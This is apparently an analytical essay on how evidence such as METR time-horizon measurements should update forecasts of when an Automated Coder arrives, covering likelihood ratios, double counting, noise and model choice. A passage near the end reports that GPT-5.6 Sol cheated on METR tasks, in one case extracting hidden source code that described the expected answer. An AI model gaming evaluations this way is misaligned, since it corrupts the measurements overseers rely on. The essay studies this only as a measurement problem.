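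Cotra's ratio came only partly from evidence, and some implied ratios don't come from evidence at all. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, lowered the August model's probability of the AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%, because he felt the model was too confident. The implied ratio for 2030 is 0.64. He then reweighted all his runs to match the new probabilities, to see what they implied for later milestones. Runs with the AC before 2030 got a weight of about 0.86, and runs with it after 2035 got about 2. This is importance weighting, except that the weights came from his judgement rather than from data.

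Late updates cause a different problem. thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, complains that many of the November updates looked like people correcting an earlier failure to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their own pace of development for months. If so, an implied ratio for METR's report includes the effect of evidence that had come out well before it. (He agreed with the direction of the updates, but put the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%.)

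A forecaster can avoid most of this by writing down the likelihoods in advance. Kokotajlo came fairly close in December 2025, when he said that AI revenue growing fourfold or more in 2026 would be evidence for shorter timelines, and that growth of twofold or less would be evidence for longer ones. To get a likelihood ratio, he would also have needed to give the probability of each outcome if the AC came early and if it came late.

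### Counting the same data twice

The formal methods assume that the parameter distributions describe what the forecaster believed *before* the observation. If she has already updated them on the observation, weighting the runs counts it twice. In the six-case model, someone who sees a "fast" reading might raise her probability of fast growth to 80% by hand and then weight the runs by the same reading. Her probability of a short timeline would then be 65% instead of the correct 60%, the same as if a second test had also read "fast".

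It is easy to count evidence twice with timeline models, because forecasters tend to update the parameters whenever they publish. The August distributions already reflected Anthropic's staff surveys and how far Claude Mythos Preview's benchmark scores were above the company's earlier trend. METR's November estimate covered Anthropic's benchmark scores since October 2025, so it presumably rested partly on Mythos Preview's scores. If so, the November filter used some of the same evidence again. A cleaner approach would start from the distributions of, say, early 2025 and weight the runs by all the evidence since then.

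Double counting can also make a forecaster too confident. Kokotajlo took the agreement between the three August methods as a reason for more confidence, and pointed out that he had guessed the parameters without working out what dates they would give. That helps, but the project acknowledges in a footnote that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the results of the simplified coding method before he set his parameters for it. A forecaster who already expects the AC in 2028 may find parameter values that lead to 2028 more plausible, and if she calibrates three methods this way, they will agree even if none of them adds information.

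### Why uncertainty can grow after an observation

More data should make a forecaster more certain on average. For an arrival date $T$ and an observation $e$, the exact statement is

$$\operatorname{Var}(T)=\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(T\mid e)]+\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[T\mid e])$$

The last term can't be negative, so the variance after the observation, averaged over possible observations, is no larger than the variance before it. A particular observation can still leave the forecaster less certain than she was.

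The six-case model has an average time to arrival of 12 years, with a standard deviation of 6.5 years. A "fast" reading lowers the average to 9.6 years and the standard deviation to 5.2. A "slow" reading raises the average to 14.4 years and the standard deviation to 6.8. Slow growth widens the differences in arrival time between smaller and larger gaps, because each additional order of magnitude takes two years to cross instead of one.

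A commenter asked whether a year of data from 2026 would reduce the uncertainty about the AC. AI Futures Project replied that it should in expectation, but that the uncertainty "could easily go up". If the AC looks further away, more of the probability moves into later decades, when compute and human labour grow more slowly, so the same uncertainty about the threshold covers many more years.

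## Why early observations say more about growth rates than about the compute threshold

A year of new data can leave the arrival date about as uncertain as before because most observations have no bearing on the threshold. If growth is steady, the time to arrival is

$$T=\frac{D}{g}$$

$D$ is the gap between today's effective compute and the threshold, in orders of magnitude (OOMs), and $g$ is the growth in effective compute, in OOMs a year. In $n$ years, effective compute will be $ng$ OOMs above today's, regardless of $D$. A benchmark score in 2027 therefore has the same probability whether $D$ is 4 OOMs or 12. $D$ affects only whether effective compute has crossed the threshold by a given date.

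In the six-case model, a "fast" reading raises the probability of fast growth from 50% to 80% but leaves the probability of each gap unchanged at one third. Each of the three gaps (4, 8 and 12 OOMs) has a weight of 0.8 from its fast-growth case and 0.2 from its slow-growth case, so all three have the same total weight of 1.0.

Statisticians call this an identification problem. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) describes models in which the data depend on only some of the parameters. Once those are known, more observations provide no further information about the rest.

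Engineers who predict when equipment will fail use the same structure. For example, they track a laser's gradual decline and count the laser as failed once the decline reaches a set level. *What Quality Engineers Need to Know about Degradation Models* (2025) warns that different thresholds applied to the same paths can give very different distributions of failure times. Unlike these engineers, who choose their threshold in advance, an AI forecaster has to guess the compute threshold.

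### What perfect knowledge of growth is worth

Suppose the gap and the growth rate are independent and both lognormal, with standard deviations of $\sigma_D$ and $\sigma_g$ in natural log. Since $\ln T=\ln D-\ln g$, the variance of log arrival time is $\sigma_D^2+\sigma_g^2$. Learning the growth rate exactly removes the second term, which is this share of the total:

$$\frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2+\sigma_D^2}$$

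If the median gap is 8 OOMs with $\sigma_D=0.6$, and median growth is 1 OOM a year with $\sigma_g=0.3$, then one standard deviation either way gives a range of 4.4 to 14.6 OOMs for the gap and 0.74 to 1.35 OOMs a year for growth. Knowing the growth rate exactly would remove 0.09/0.45, or 20%, of the variance, reducing the standard deviation only from 0.67 to 0.60.

The forecaster starts with a 68% range of 4.1 to 15.6 years. If she learns that growth is exactly 1 OOM a year, the range narrows to 4.4 to 14.6 years. If she learns the gap instead, it narrows to 5.9 to 10.8 years.

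The same assumptions limit the likelihood ratio. Let "short" mean arrival within 8 years, which has a prior probability of 50%, and suppose growth turns out to be 1.35 OOMs a year, one standard deviation above the median. Arrival is then early if the gap is under 10.8 OOMs, which has a probability of 69%. The ratio is 0.69/0.31, or 2.2. For growth $z$ standard deviations above the median, it is

$$\frac{\Phi(z\sigma_g/\sigma_D)}{1-\Phi(z\sigma_g/\sigma_D)}$$

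| Uncertainty about the gap, $\sigma_D$ | Ratio at $z=1$ | Ratio at $z=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.3 | 43 |
| 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.3 |
| 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

Collecting more evidence that depends only on growth, or measuring it more precisely, can't raise the likelihood ratio above these figures. After any set of scores, the probability of a short timeline is an average over the growth rates that are still possible, so it can't exceed the probability given the fastest of them. That is why even a perfect test in the six-case model has a ratio of 2. The continuous version has no single maximum, but with $\sigma_D=0.6$ a ratio above 5.3 requires growth so fast that the forecaster gave it a probability of only about 2%.

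Real measurements contain error, which weakens the evidence. If the error is as large as her own uncertainty about growth, a reading of 1.35 OOMs a year gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 instead of 2.2. Scores also reflect only past growth, while the arrival date depends on future growth too. Uncertainty about a later slowdown or speed-up adds to the denominator of the variance formula, as uncertainty about the gap does.

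### What non-arrival adds

As with Cotra's anchors, the absence of the milestone is evidence about the threshold, but this evidence accumulates slowly. In the example, three years of growth at 1 OOM a year without reaching the milestone rule out the lowest 5% of the distribution for the gap and raise the median gap, measured from the starting point, from 8 OOMs to 8.3.

Fast growth without arrival is also slight evidence that the compute threshold is higher than she thought. If growth was really 1.35 OOMs a year over those three years, effective compute has passed 13% of the threshold distribution instead of 5%, and the median gap rises to 8.8 OOMs.

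### Measuring how close present AI is

A forecaster can do better by measuring something now whose value at the milestone is known. Time horizons serve this purpose poorly, as Kwa explains in a January 2026 note for METR. People can't delegate every task shorter than an AI's 50% horizon, because some work needs 98% reliability or more. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the degree of automation. To convert horizons into a research speed-up, someone would have to measure how long people spend writing prompts, waiting and checking the results.

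Very long horizons are not well defined. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace an employee who gets normal feedback from a manager, or one who works entirely alone. There is no right answer, because none of METR's tasks involve interacting with a person. He is much more confident about the trend's slope, which hardly changes whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. METR's data therefore give a fairly good estimate of the growth rate but a poor one of the threshold.

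Coding uplift is more promising. AI Futures Project adopted it in August 2026, partly because it was unclear whether *any* finite time horizon corresponds to the Automated Coder (AC). The forecaster enters today's uplift, its growth rate, and an assumption about how widely coding tasks vary in difficulty. The model then calculates the capability level at which AI can do all the coding.

The uplift that corresponds to the AC is also uncertain, but less so. Kokotajlo's simplified calculation put it at 20, while the full model's median is 32. With his five-month doubling time for uplift minus 1, using 32 instead of 20 puts the AC only three and a half months later.

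The weak point is measurement. As the four runs of Kwa's model showed, a forecaster needs at least two readings of automation to learn how quickly it rises, and small errors in them have a huge effect on the threshold. Suppose AI automates 37.5% of AI research today, and the milestone is 95%. The 80% time horizon is 49 minutes and grows eightfold a year, and the log-odds of automation keep rising at last year's rate. The result then depends on what the share was a year ago:

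| Share automated a year ago | Years to 95% | 80% horizon at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.9 | 1.5 working years |
| 25% | 5.9 | 83 working years |
| 30% | 10.3 | over 700,000 working years |

Nobody can yet measure the automated share to within 5 percentage points. The dates are less sensitive than the horizons, but they still differ by more than six years.

We also have little historical data for checking such a link. Kwa wanted to test his eight-parameter model on data from before 2026 but concluded in his METR note that this was probably not feasible, because AI had automated so little research before 2025. The extrapolation assumes that AI will automate the last tasks as easily as the early ones, and no observation so far tests that.

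### When beliefs about growth and the gap are linked

The argument so far has assumed that growth and the gap are independent. If a forecaster links them, as Lifland and Jurkovic linked the difficulty of their obstacles, growth data also bear on the threshold. The probability of an observation $e$ for a given gap is

$$P(e\mid D)=\int P(e\mid g)\,p(g\mid D)\,dg$$

If growth is independent of the gap, $p(g\mid D)$ is the same for every $D$, so the likelihood ratio between any two thresholds is 1. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, show that averaging over the identified parameter (here, growth) lets the data inform the unidentified one (the threshold). The data still inform the threshold only through the forecaster's prior beliefs about how the two are related.

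Those beliefs can change the answer completely. With the same numbers as before, and growth one standard deviation above its median, the ratio for arrival within 8 years is:

| Correlation between log gap and log growth | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 7.1 |
| 0 | 2.2 |
| +0.5 | 1.0 |

In the last row, fast growth raises the expected gap by exactly enough to cancel its effect on the arrival date.

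Decent arguments exist for either sign. AI research might be easier than people thought, which would mean both fast growth and a small gap. Brendan Halstead reasoned similarly in AI Futures Project's August update, taking early signs of human-level research taste as evidence that human-level coding was nearer too. On the other hand, Kwa points out that developers can train AI on anything a program can grade. A time horizon might therefore grow quickly because METR's tasks resemble that training, in which case each doubling reflects a smaller gain in ability at real work and the AC requires a longer horizon.

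Kokotajlo encountered a link of the second kind in December 2025, when he reran his model with a steady exponential trend instead of an accelerating one. With his other parameters unchanged, the projected arrival of the AC moved back five years, to 2034. With the recent four-month doubling time, it was 2030. But he told readers of the AI Futures Project's post that he wasn't sure he should have kept the required horizon the same, because a different trend would change how he interpreted horizons in general.

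A commenter on the post preferred a steady exponential trend and thought that an 80% horizon of about a month might already be enough for a superhuman coder. AI Futures Project called that combination reasonable. Lifland, who expected doublings to get easier, required a horizon of 125 years. A simulation that draws the trend and the requirement independently will sometimes pair the steady trend with the 125-year requirement, which gives very late dates that neither side defended.

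### Kokotajlo's revised horizon requirement

In April 2026 Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon required for the AC from three years to one year. AI Futures Project attributes the change to "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6". If the time horizon keeps doubling every four months, the lower requirement moves the AC's predicted arrival forward by about six months.

This update could not have come from the model, in which Claude Opus 4.6's score doesn't depend on the required horizon. METR's task suite couldn't test the requirement directly either, because METR considered its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and a working year is about 2,000 hours.

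Lowering the requirement was legitimate in principle. His requirement, like Lifland's, is mostly a judgement about how well METR's tasks represent real coding. If an AI is more useful at work than its measured horizon suggests, that is evidence that the tasks are a better guide than he had thought, and so that the requirement is lower.

The evidence didn't have to be very strong. In December, Kokotajlo had asked whether a one-month horizon was enough for the AC or whether it needed 100 years. The midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale is 2.9 years, very close to his estimate at the time. If we treat the range as an 80% interval (he didn't present it as one), a three-year median with that spread gives about a 35% chance that one year is enough. Raising that chance to 50% takes a likelihood ratio of only 1.9.

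This may count the same evidence twice, though. In the same update he shortened the doubling time, partly because new models had stayed on the faster trend. Opus 4.6 presumably impressed him partly because it could do long tasks, but the timeline model already included its time horizon. He should have lowered the requirement only for usefulness that the horizon didn't predict, and the published explanation doesn't separate that from the usefulness it did predict.

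AI Futures Project suggested that the real-world change might have been even bigger than the change in METR's trend. Its example was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose annualised revenue passed \$2.5 billion nine months after release. That is some evidence of greater usefulness, but sales can also surge when a steadily improving product first becomes good enough to pay for.

If impressive models lower the requirement, disappointing ones should raise it. AI Futures Project agreed with a reader who suggested that its forecasts were fairly sensitive to the general impressiveness of new models. This is fine as long as the sensitivity works in both directions. If dull models leave the requirement unchanged, these updates can only move the forecast earlier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* claims that AI does much worse on real research than on benchmarks. That is a reason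 to raise the requirement again, so the claim offers a test of whether the forecasts update both ways.

So the cut was a reasonable kind of inference, but nobody else can check whether a factor of three was the right size. Others could have checked this against a written prediction, made before Opus 4.6 came out, of what an AI with a 12-hour horizon would be able to do at work.

### When growth matters more than the threshold

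The growth rate can still matter more to a forecast than the threshold does. In Astral Codex Ten's review of the biological anchors model, Alexander argues that Cotra's choice of anchors barely mattered over a gap of about 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs), whereas her error about growth ruined the forecast. Crossing 12 OOMs takes about 22 years at the 3.6-fold yearly growth he says she expected, and 12 years at the actual 10.7-fold. To make the same ten-year error through the threshold alone, Cotra would have had to set it 5.5 OOMs, or about 300,000 times, too high.

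Alexander overstates how little the anchors matter. The medians of the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors are 5 OOMs apart, which is nine years at the slower rate. But his main point still holds when calculated with Cotra's own weights. Leaving out the 10% she reserved for higher thresholds, the gaps from GPT-3 to the anchors' medians have a $\sigma_D$ of about 0.30. The growth estimate was off by a factor of 1.85 in OOMs a year, or 0.62 in natural log. Learning the true growth rate would have removed 81% of the variance if that error was one standard deviation, and 51% if it was two.

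The formula depends on proportional uncertainty, so the balance between the growth rate and the threshold can change as the milestone gets nearer. A gap of 12 OOMs, give or take 3, is uncertain by a quarter. If compute grows by 6 OOMs and the milestone hasn't arrived, the remaining gap is about 6 OOMs, still give or take nearly 3, so it is uncertain by almost half. By then, forecasters have also had years to measure growth, which should make them less uncertain about its rate.

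The AC forecasts of 2026 are closer to this later stage. A required horizon between one month and 100 years is 7.7 to 17.9 doublings beyond Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon. Treating that range as an 80% interval gives a $\sigma_D$ of 0.33. Doubling times between four and seven months give a $\sigma_g$ of 0.22. Learning the doubling time exactly would then remove about 30% of the variance in log arrival time, and learning the required horizon would remove the other 70%.

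The growth rate could become the larger unknown again if AI has started to speed up its own development, as METR's November report on Anthropic suggests. Suppose the 80% interval for average growth until the AC arrives runs from the current rate to three times that rate. Then $\sigma_g$ rises to 0.43, and learning the growth rate would remove 63% of the variance.

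## How parameter uncertainty changes the ratio

Uncertainty about growth and the threshold determines the width of a forecast for when the Automated Coder (AC) will arrive. A likelihood ratio depends on that uncertainty and on choices that don't affect the arrival date, such as how much error to expect in a measured time horizon.

### Observation noise

A measured time horizon of at least 16 hours, about four months after Claude Opus 4.5, was 2.6 times as likely if the horizon doubled every four months as if it doubled every seven, with noise of 0.5 in natural log. The table shows what happens to the ratio between the two doubling times if only the noise or the event changes:

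| Measured horizon | Noise of 0.3 | Noise of 0.5 | Noise of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 hours | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| At least 16 hours | 9.3 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| At least 24 hours | 31 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| At least 40 hours | 158 | 6.9 | 2.3 |

The ratio for 10 hours changes by a factor of two across the row, and the ratio for 40 hours by a factor of almost 70. The reason is easiest to see for an exact reading $x$ (in natural log). If $\mu_4$ and $\mu_7$ are the logs of the two predictions and $s$ is the noise, then

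$$\ln(\text{ratio})=\frac{\mu_4-\mu_7}{s^2}\left(x-\frac{\mu_4+\mu_7}{2}\right)$$

The predictions are 10.7 and 7.9 hours, with a midpoint of 9.2 hours. The log ratio is proportional to the reading's distance from that midpoint, so the effect of an error in $s$ is small near the midpoint and grows with distance.

The ratios for extreme readings also depend on the shape of the noise distribution. Suppose the noise is 0.3 for 90% of readings and 1 for the other 10%, perhaps because some tasks were broken. The ratio for at least 10 hours barely changes, from 2.7 to 2.4. For 16 hours it falls from 9.3 to 3.5, and for 40 hours from 158 to 1.8, because a 40-hour reading is now almost certainly a bad measurement under either trend. There are too few readings to know how common such errors are, so the ratios are least reliable for the events that look most decisive.

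According to METR, its 95% intervals often extend a factor of 2 in each direction, which implies a realistic noise level of about 0.35, measured as a standard deviation in natural log units. Its original interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which implies 0.62. These intervals mainly reflect which tasks happen to be in the suite. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%, and leaving out the public tasks lowers Claude Opus 4.6's from about 12 hours to 7.

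Most of these alternatives lower the newest models' horizons, so the current estimates for those models may be biased upward as well as noisy. A forecaster can account for this possible bias by drawing a correction to the recent estimates in each Monte Carlo run. Kwa points out in his note for METR that errors are correlated across AI models, so comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise than one would expect from their separate intervals.

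If she can't choose between noise levels of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, she should average the event's probability over all three for each trend, then divide one average by the other. The averages are 0.20 and 0.093, for a ratio of 2.2. Averaging the three ratios would give 4.5, which is too high because it gives too much weight to the low-noise case, in which the event was unlikely under both trends.

The AC ratio changes much less. With the earlier assumptions about how often each trend leads to an AC before 2030, it is 1.8, 1.4 and 1.2 at the three noise levels.

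### The width of the priors

Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, also warn that a Bayes factor can depend on the prior even when estimates barely do. Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox*, gives an example with 50 observations whose mean is two standard errors from zero. The first hypothesis is that the true mean is exactly zero, and the second is that it follows a normal distribution around zero. The ratio of the first hypothesis to the second is 0.83 if that distribution has a standard deviation of 0.8, but 1.47 if the standard deviation is 1.5, so the same data favour the second hypothesis in one case and the first in the other. The estimate of the mean under the second hypothesis only moves from 0.274 to 0.280.

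The likelihood of the second hypothesis is an average over every mean it allows. A wider prior puts more weight on means that fit the data badly, so the average falls. The estimate hardly changes, because it depends only on the relative weights of different means, and those stay almost the same in the narrow range that fits the data.

This is also one way to understand Lindley's paradox, in which a result is statistically significant evidence against a hypothesis but the Bayes factor supports it. Dennis Lindley presented the paradox in 1957 as an effect of growing sample size. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (Robert, 2013) shows that the same formula applies when the prior keeps getting wider. As it widens, the ratio in favour of the exact value grows without limit, whatever the observation.

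The same thing can happen with timelines if a forecaster includes explosive growth among her fast worlds. For example, METR measured a horizon of 17.4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. With noise of 0.5, the ratio is 2.1 in favour of fast growth if the predicted horizon is 10.7 hours in every fast world and 7.9 in every slow one. If the predictions for fast worlds instead spread around 10.7 hours by a factor of 2.7 each way (one standard deviation), the ratio falls to 1.4. With a factor of 7.4, it falls to 0.8. Her estimate of the true horizon in fast worlds is 15.8 hours with the smaller spread and 16.9 with the larger, so she would report nearly the same capability in both cases but update towards fast growth in the first and towards slow growth in the second.

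Kass and Raftery also describe conditions under which the prior on a parameter shared by both hypotheses matters much less than the prior on the parameter being tested. But that result relies on a fairly large sample. Both trends share the observation noise, and with a single reading it still changes the 16-hour ratio from 9.3 to 1.6.

### Boundaries and events

The likelihood ratio also changes with the dividing date, even when the parameters are fixed. The forecaster in the earlier example has a median gap to the threshold of 8 OOMs ($\sigma_D=0.6$) and median growth of 1 OOM a year ($\sigma_g=0.3$). She measures growth of 1.35 OOMs a year, with an error of 0.3 in natural log.

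| "Short" means arrival within | Probability before | Probability after | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 15% | 20% | 1.4 |
| 8 years | 50% | 59% | 1.5 |
| 16 years | 85% | 91% | 1.7 |
| 30 years | 97.6% | 99.0% | 2.4 |

The largest ratio goes with the smallest change in probability. At 30 years, the long group contains only runs with very slow growth, a very large gap or both, so a fast reading is unlikely in that group and the ratio is large. But she had already given the group a very low probability, so the reading could lower it only slightly. A ratio reported without its prior odds can therefore make an update sound more important than it is.

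As with the index score of 80, defining the event as "at least 16 hours" when the reading was exactly 16 exaggerates the ratio, because it also counts higher readings that did not occur. With noise of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, the ratio is 6.3, 1.9 and 1.3 for the exact reading, and 9.3, 2.6 and 1.6 for "at least 16 hours". Robert quotes Harold Jeffreys's similar complaint that a significance test may reject a true hypothesis "because it has not predicted observable results that have not occurred".

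Choosing the event after seeing the results causes a different error. Suppose a commentator would have written about any reading of at least 16 hours, and there were ten independent readings. Each had a probability of 0.21 of reaching 16 hours under the faster trend and 0.08 under the slower. The probability that at least one did is then 0.90 or 0.56, so the ratio is 1.6 instead of the 2.6 for a single reading. With five readings, the ratio is 2.0.

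Selecting the highest published time horizon also introduces an upward bias. If five systems have the same true horizon and their measurements have independent noise of 0.5, the highest reading will typically be about 1.8 times the true value. Correlated errors would reduce this bias. A forecaster who defines her event by the highest published horizon needs a link function that predicts the highest of several readings.

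She also has to allow for missing measurements. METR warns that its published horizons don't cover all of the most capable models, and lists Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among those it hadn't reported. It publishes an estimate when it is confident in it. Very long horizons are harder to estimate confidently, so a missing measurement isn't evidence of slow progress.

### Measurement intervals and lower bounds

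METR's 95% interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, which implies a measurement error of about 0.48. Suppose the true horizons of leading systems also scatter around the trend, by 0.3. The probability of a reading $r$ is then an average over the possible true horizons $h$:

$$P(r\mid H)=\int P(r\mid h)\,p(h\mid H)\,dh$$

A rough version needs only four possible true horizons. The last column gives the chance of a reading near 17.4 hours, relative to its chance when the true horizon is 18 hours:

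| True horizon | Probability, 4-month doubling | Probability, 7-month doubling | Relative chance of the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 5 hours or less | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| About 8 hours | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| About 12 hours | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| About 18 hours or more | 0.12 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

Multiplying each trend's probabilities by the last column and adding the products gives 0.58 for the faster trend and 0.32 for the slower, a ratio of 1.8. Treating 17.4 hours as exact would have given a ratio of 8.3. Most of that apparent evidence disappears because a true horizon of 8 or 12 hours could easily have produced the same reading.

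When both distributions are lognormal, the forecaster can skip the table and add the variances, which gives a total spread of $\sqrt{0.48^2+0.3^2}$, or about 0.56. The real interval doesn't quite fit a lognormal, because its upper end, 55 hours, is proportionally further from 17.4 than its lower end, 8.5 hours.

The forecaster could instead treat the reading as a lower bound of 16 hours, because the suite is unreliable beyond that point. The total spread of 0.56 then gives a ratio of 2.2, assuming the true result is above the bound.

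Kwa's note mentions the same approach for human completion times. If a person gives up after 6 hours, METR could count the attempt as evidence that the task takes longer than 6 hours. METR leaves such attempts out because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, but including them would increase its estimates of task length.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to use as evidence because its estimated horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if cheating attempts are left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR (2026) found that it cheated at a higher rate than any public model tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The 95% interval is 5 to 40 hours for the 11.3-hour estimate and 13 to 11,400 hours for the 71-hour estimate. The second interval is so wide because leaving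 out cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

METR published these results about seven months after Opus 4.5 came out. Starting from Opus 4.5's corrected 4.9 hours, a four-month doubling time predicts 16.5 hours and a seven-month one predicts 9.8. With the same scatter of 0.3 around each trend, the ratios are:

| Use of the result | 4-month against 7-month doubling | AC before 2030 against later |
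|---|---|---|
| 11.3 hours, as a normal reading | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| At least 11.3 hours | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 71 hours, with its very wide interval | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| At least 270 hours, with the same error as the 71-hour reading | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| At least 270 hours, with total noise of 0.5 | nearly 700 | 2.0 |

The first row uses METR's standard scoring, which is the most consistent choice if the trend comes from models scored the same way. But cheating on a task doesn't prove that a model couldn't have solved it honestly. If the cheated attempts are not evidence about ability, 11.3 hours is better treated as a lower bound, and the evidence then favors the other hypothesis. If the model cheated mostly on tasks it couldn't do, the first row is closer to the truth.

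METR based its judgement that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way to assess the model, but if a forecaster used the judgement to choose a row and then used that row to test the trend, they would be counting the trend as evidence for itself.

The ratio of nearly 700 comes from dividing two tiny tail probabilities, so it isn't credible. Even if it were, it would raise the AC ratio only to its limit of 2.0. The three scores also come from a single set of attempts, so multiplying their ratios would be a mistake.

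### Reporting a ratio and ranking its parameters

Lund and Iyer (2016), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, argue that no single ratio can be an authoritative measure of the evidence, since different assumptions can fit the available data and still give different answers. For timeline models, a reasonable procedure is:

1. Calculate the ratio at the central settings and take its base-10 logarithm. Ratios of 2 and 1/2 then become 0.30 and −0.30, which are equally strong in opposite directions.
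2. Change one parameter at a time and recalculate. Kass and Raftery suggest halving and doubling the spread of a prior. Using the same random draws each time keeps sampling error from looking like sensitivity.
3. Rank the parameters by the distance between their lowest and highest log ratios.
4. Vary the most important ones together.
5. Publish the central log ratio with its range, the exact event, the dividing date and the prior odds.

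In the growth example with the 8-year boundary, the central ratio is 1.46, a log ratio of 0.16. Halving and doubling each parameter gives:

| Parameter | Median years to arrival (halved, doubled) | Likelihood ratio (halved, doubled) | Distance in log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median growth, 1 OOM a year | 16, 4 | 3.4, 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Measurement error, 0.3 | 8, 8 | 1.9, 1.2 | 0.21 |
| Uncertainty about the gap, 0.6 | 8, 8 | 1.9, 1.2 | 0.20 |
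| Uncertainty about growth, 0.3 | 8, 8 | 1.2, 1.8 | 0.19 |
| Median gap, 8 OOMs | 4, 16 | 1.7, 1.4 | 0.10 |

The forecaster would report a log ratio of 0.16, with a range from −0.19 to 0.54. Much of that range comes from uncertainty about how much growth she expected, since a reading of 1.35 OOMs a year is above an expectation of 0.5 but below an expectation of 2. Few people who follow AI closely would be wrong about their own expectations by a factor of two, so she might use a narrower range for expected growth, such as the spread of other informed forecasters' medians.

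Changing one parameter at a time can miss combined effects. Halving either the measurement error or the uncertainty about the gap raises the ratio to 1.9, but halving both raises it to 3.3. *Assessing Bayes factor surfaces using interactive visualization and computer surrogate modeling* deals with this by plotting the Bayes factor over a range of prior settings.

The range helps readers who would choose other settings. For her own update, the forecaster needs a single ratio, which she gets by averaging the probabilities over all the settings she considers plausible. Kass and Raftery, adapting a scale from Jeffreys, describe a ratio below 3.2 as "not worth more than a bare mention", and every AC ratio calculated here from a time horizon falls in that category. They call their categories rough, though, and a ratio of 1.8 still raises a 50% probability to 64%, which could matter to someone planning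 around the date.

The table also shows why ranking parameters by their effect on the arrival date can't replace ranking them by their effect on the ratio. Halving the median growth rate and doubling the median gap both move the median arrival from 8 years to 16, but the first raises the ratio from 1.46 to 3.4, while the second lowers it slightly, to 1.4. Measurement error doesn't affect the arrival date, but it ranks second for the ratio.

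The AI Futures Model has a similar mismatch. Kwa reported for METR that the setting for whether later doublings of the time horizon get easier could move the AC's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049. That setting hardly changes the predicted time horizon four months ahead, so it affects the 16-hour ratio only by changing how often each trend leads to an AC before 2030.

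## How the choice of model changes the ratio

Varying a model's parameters shows how much a likelihood ratio depends on their values, but the model's equations are uncertain too. Several curves fit AI's measured time horizons about equally well but give arrival dates for the Automated Coder (AC) that differ by years. A ratio calculated from only one of these curves doesn't account for this disagreement.

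### Four curves through the same data

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) reanalyses METR's task results with item response theory, a method that exam designers use to compare students who answered different questions. The method gives each system an ability and each task a difficulty, using an equation of the same form as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's curve treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. Moss lets difficulty rise with the logarithm of the time a task takes a person, but adds random variation because two tasks that each take a person an hour may not be equally hard for AI. He fits all of this jointly with a trend in ability over release dates.

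Moss tried four shapes for that trend and calculated when each would reach a 50% time horizon of one month and of 125 years. Lifland thought the AC required the longer horizon.

| Trend in ability | Growth of the horizon | 1 month | 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | faster than exponential | November 2027 | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
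| Power law | slower or faster than exponential | January 2028 | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | levels off | almost never | almost never |

(Moss seems to count about 730 calendar hours to the month. With METR's 167 working hours, his linear trend would imply a horizon of under an hour at the end of 2025, when METR measured 4.9 hours. Working hours would make the linear dates about nine months earlier.)

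Moss compared the fits using a score that adds up the log probability a model gives to each result when fitted to the others. The four scores differ by at most about 6. If that were an exact log likelihood ratio, it would favour the best curve over the worst by a factor of about 400. But each score has sampling error, and Moss treats the four fits as equally good. The score also measures how well a curve fills gaps in past data rather than how well it forecasts.

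New readings will not clearly distinguish the linear and quadratic trends for a while. A rough interpolation between Moss's dates puts the horizon predicted by the quadratic trend at less than twice the linear prediction at the end of 2026, and at four or five times the linear prediction at the end of 2027. If the noise in the natural log of the horizon has a standard deviation of 0.5, a reading exactly on the quadratic prediction would favour that trend by a factor of about 2 at the end of 2026 and more than 50 a year later. Uncertainty about each trend's parameters would lower both factors.

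Moss also fitted a curve that goes to infinity on a particular date. The data hardly changed his prior estimate of that date, so their likelihood ratio between an early singularity and a late one is about 1.

A METR researcher replied that the other curves probably wouldn't fit the trend since 2019 as well as a linear or slightly accelerating one. Moss then refitted all four curves to the longer series. Their scores differed by only about 3 points, though every smooth curve fit poorly around a visible kink in the data.

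Moss's results fared worse in the argument over 80% horizons. He had claimed that METR's figures were about ten times too long because they described a task of typical difficulty for its length. On a random task of that length, the hard cases lower the average success rate more than the easy ones raise it. METR's researchers answered that their curve already includes this effect, since they fit it to all the tasks at each length, and Moss withdrew his description of their method. For a model that was probably Claude Opus 4.5, METR's estimate of the 80% horizon at the time was 42 minutes, while Moss's was 110 minutes for a typical task and about 5 minutes for a random one.

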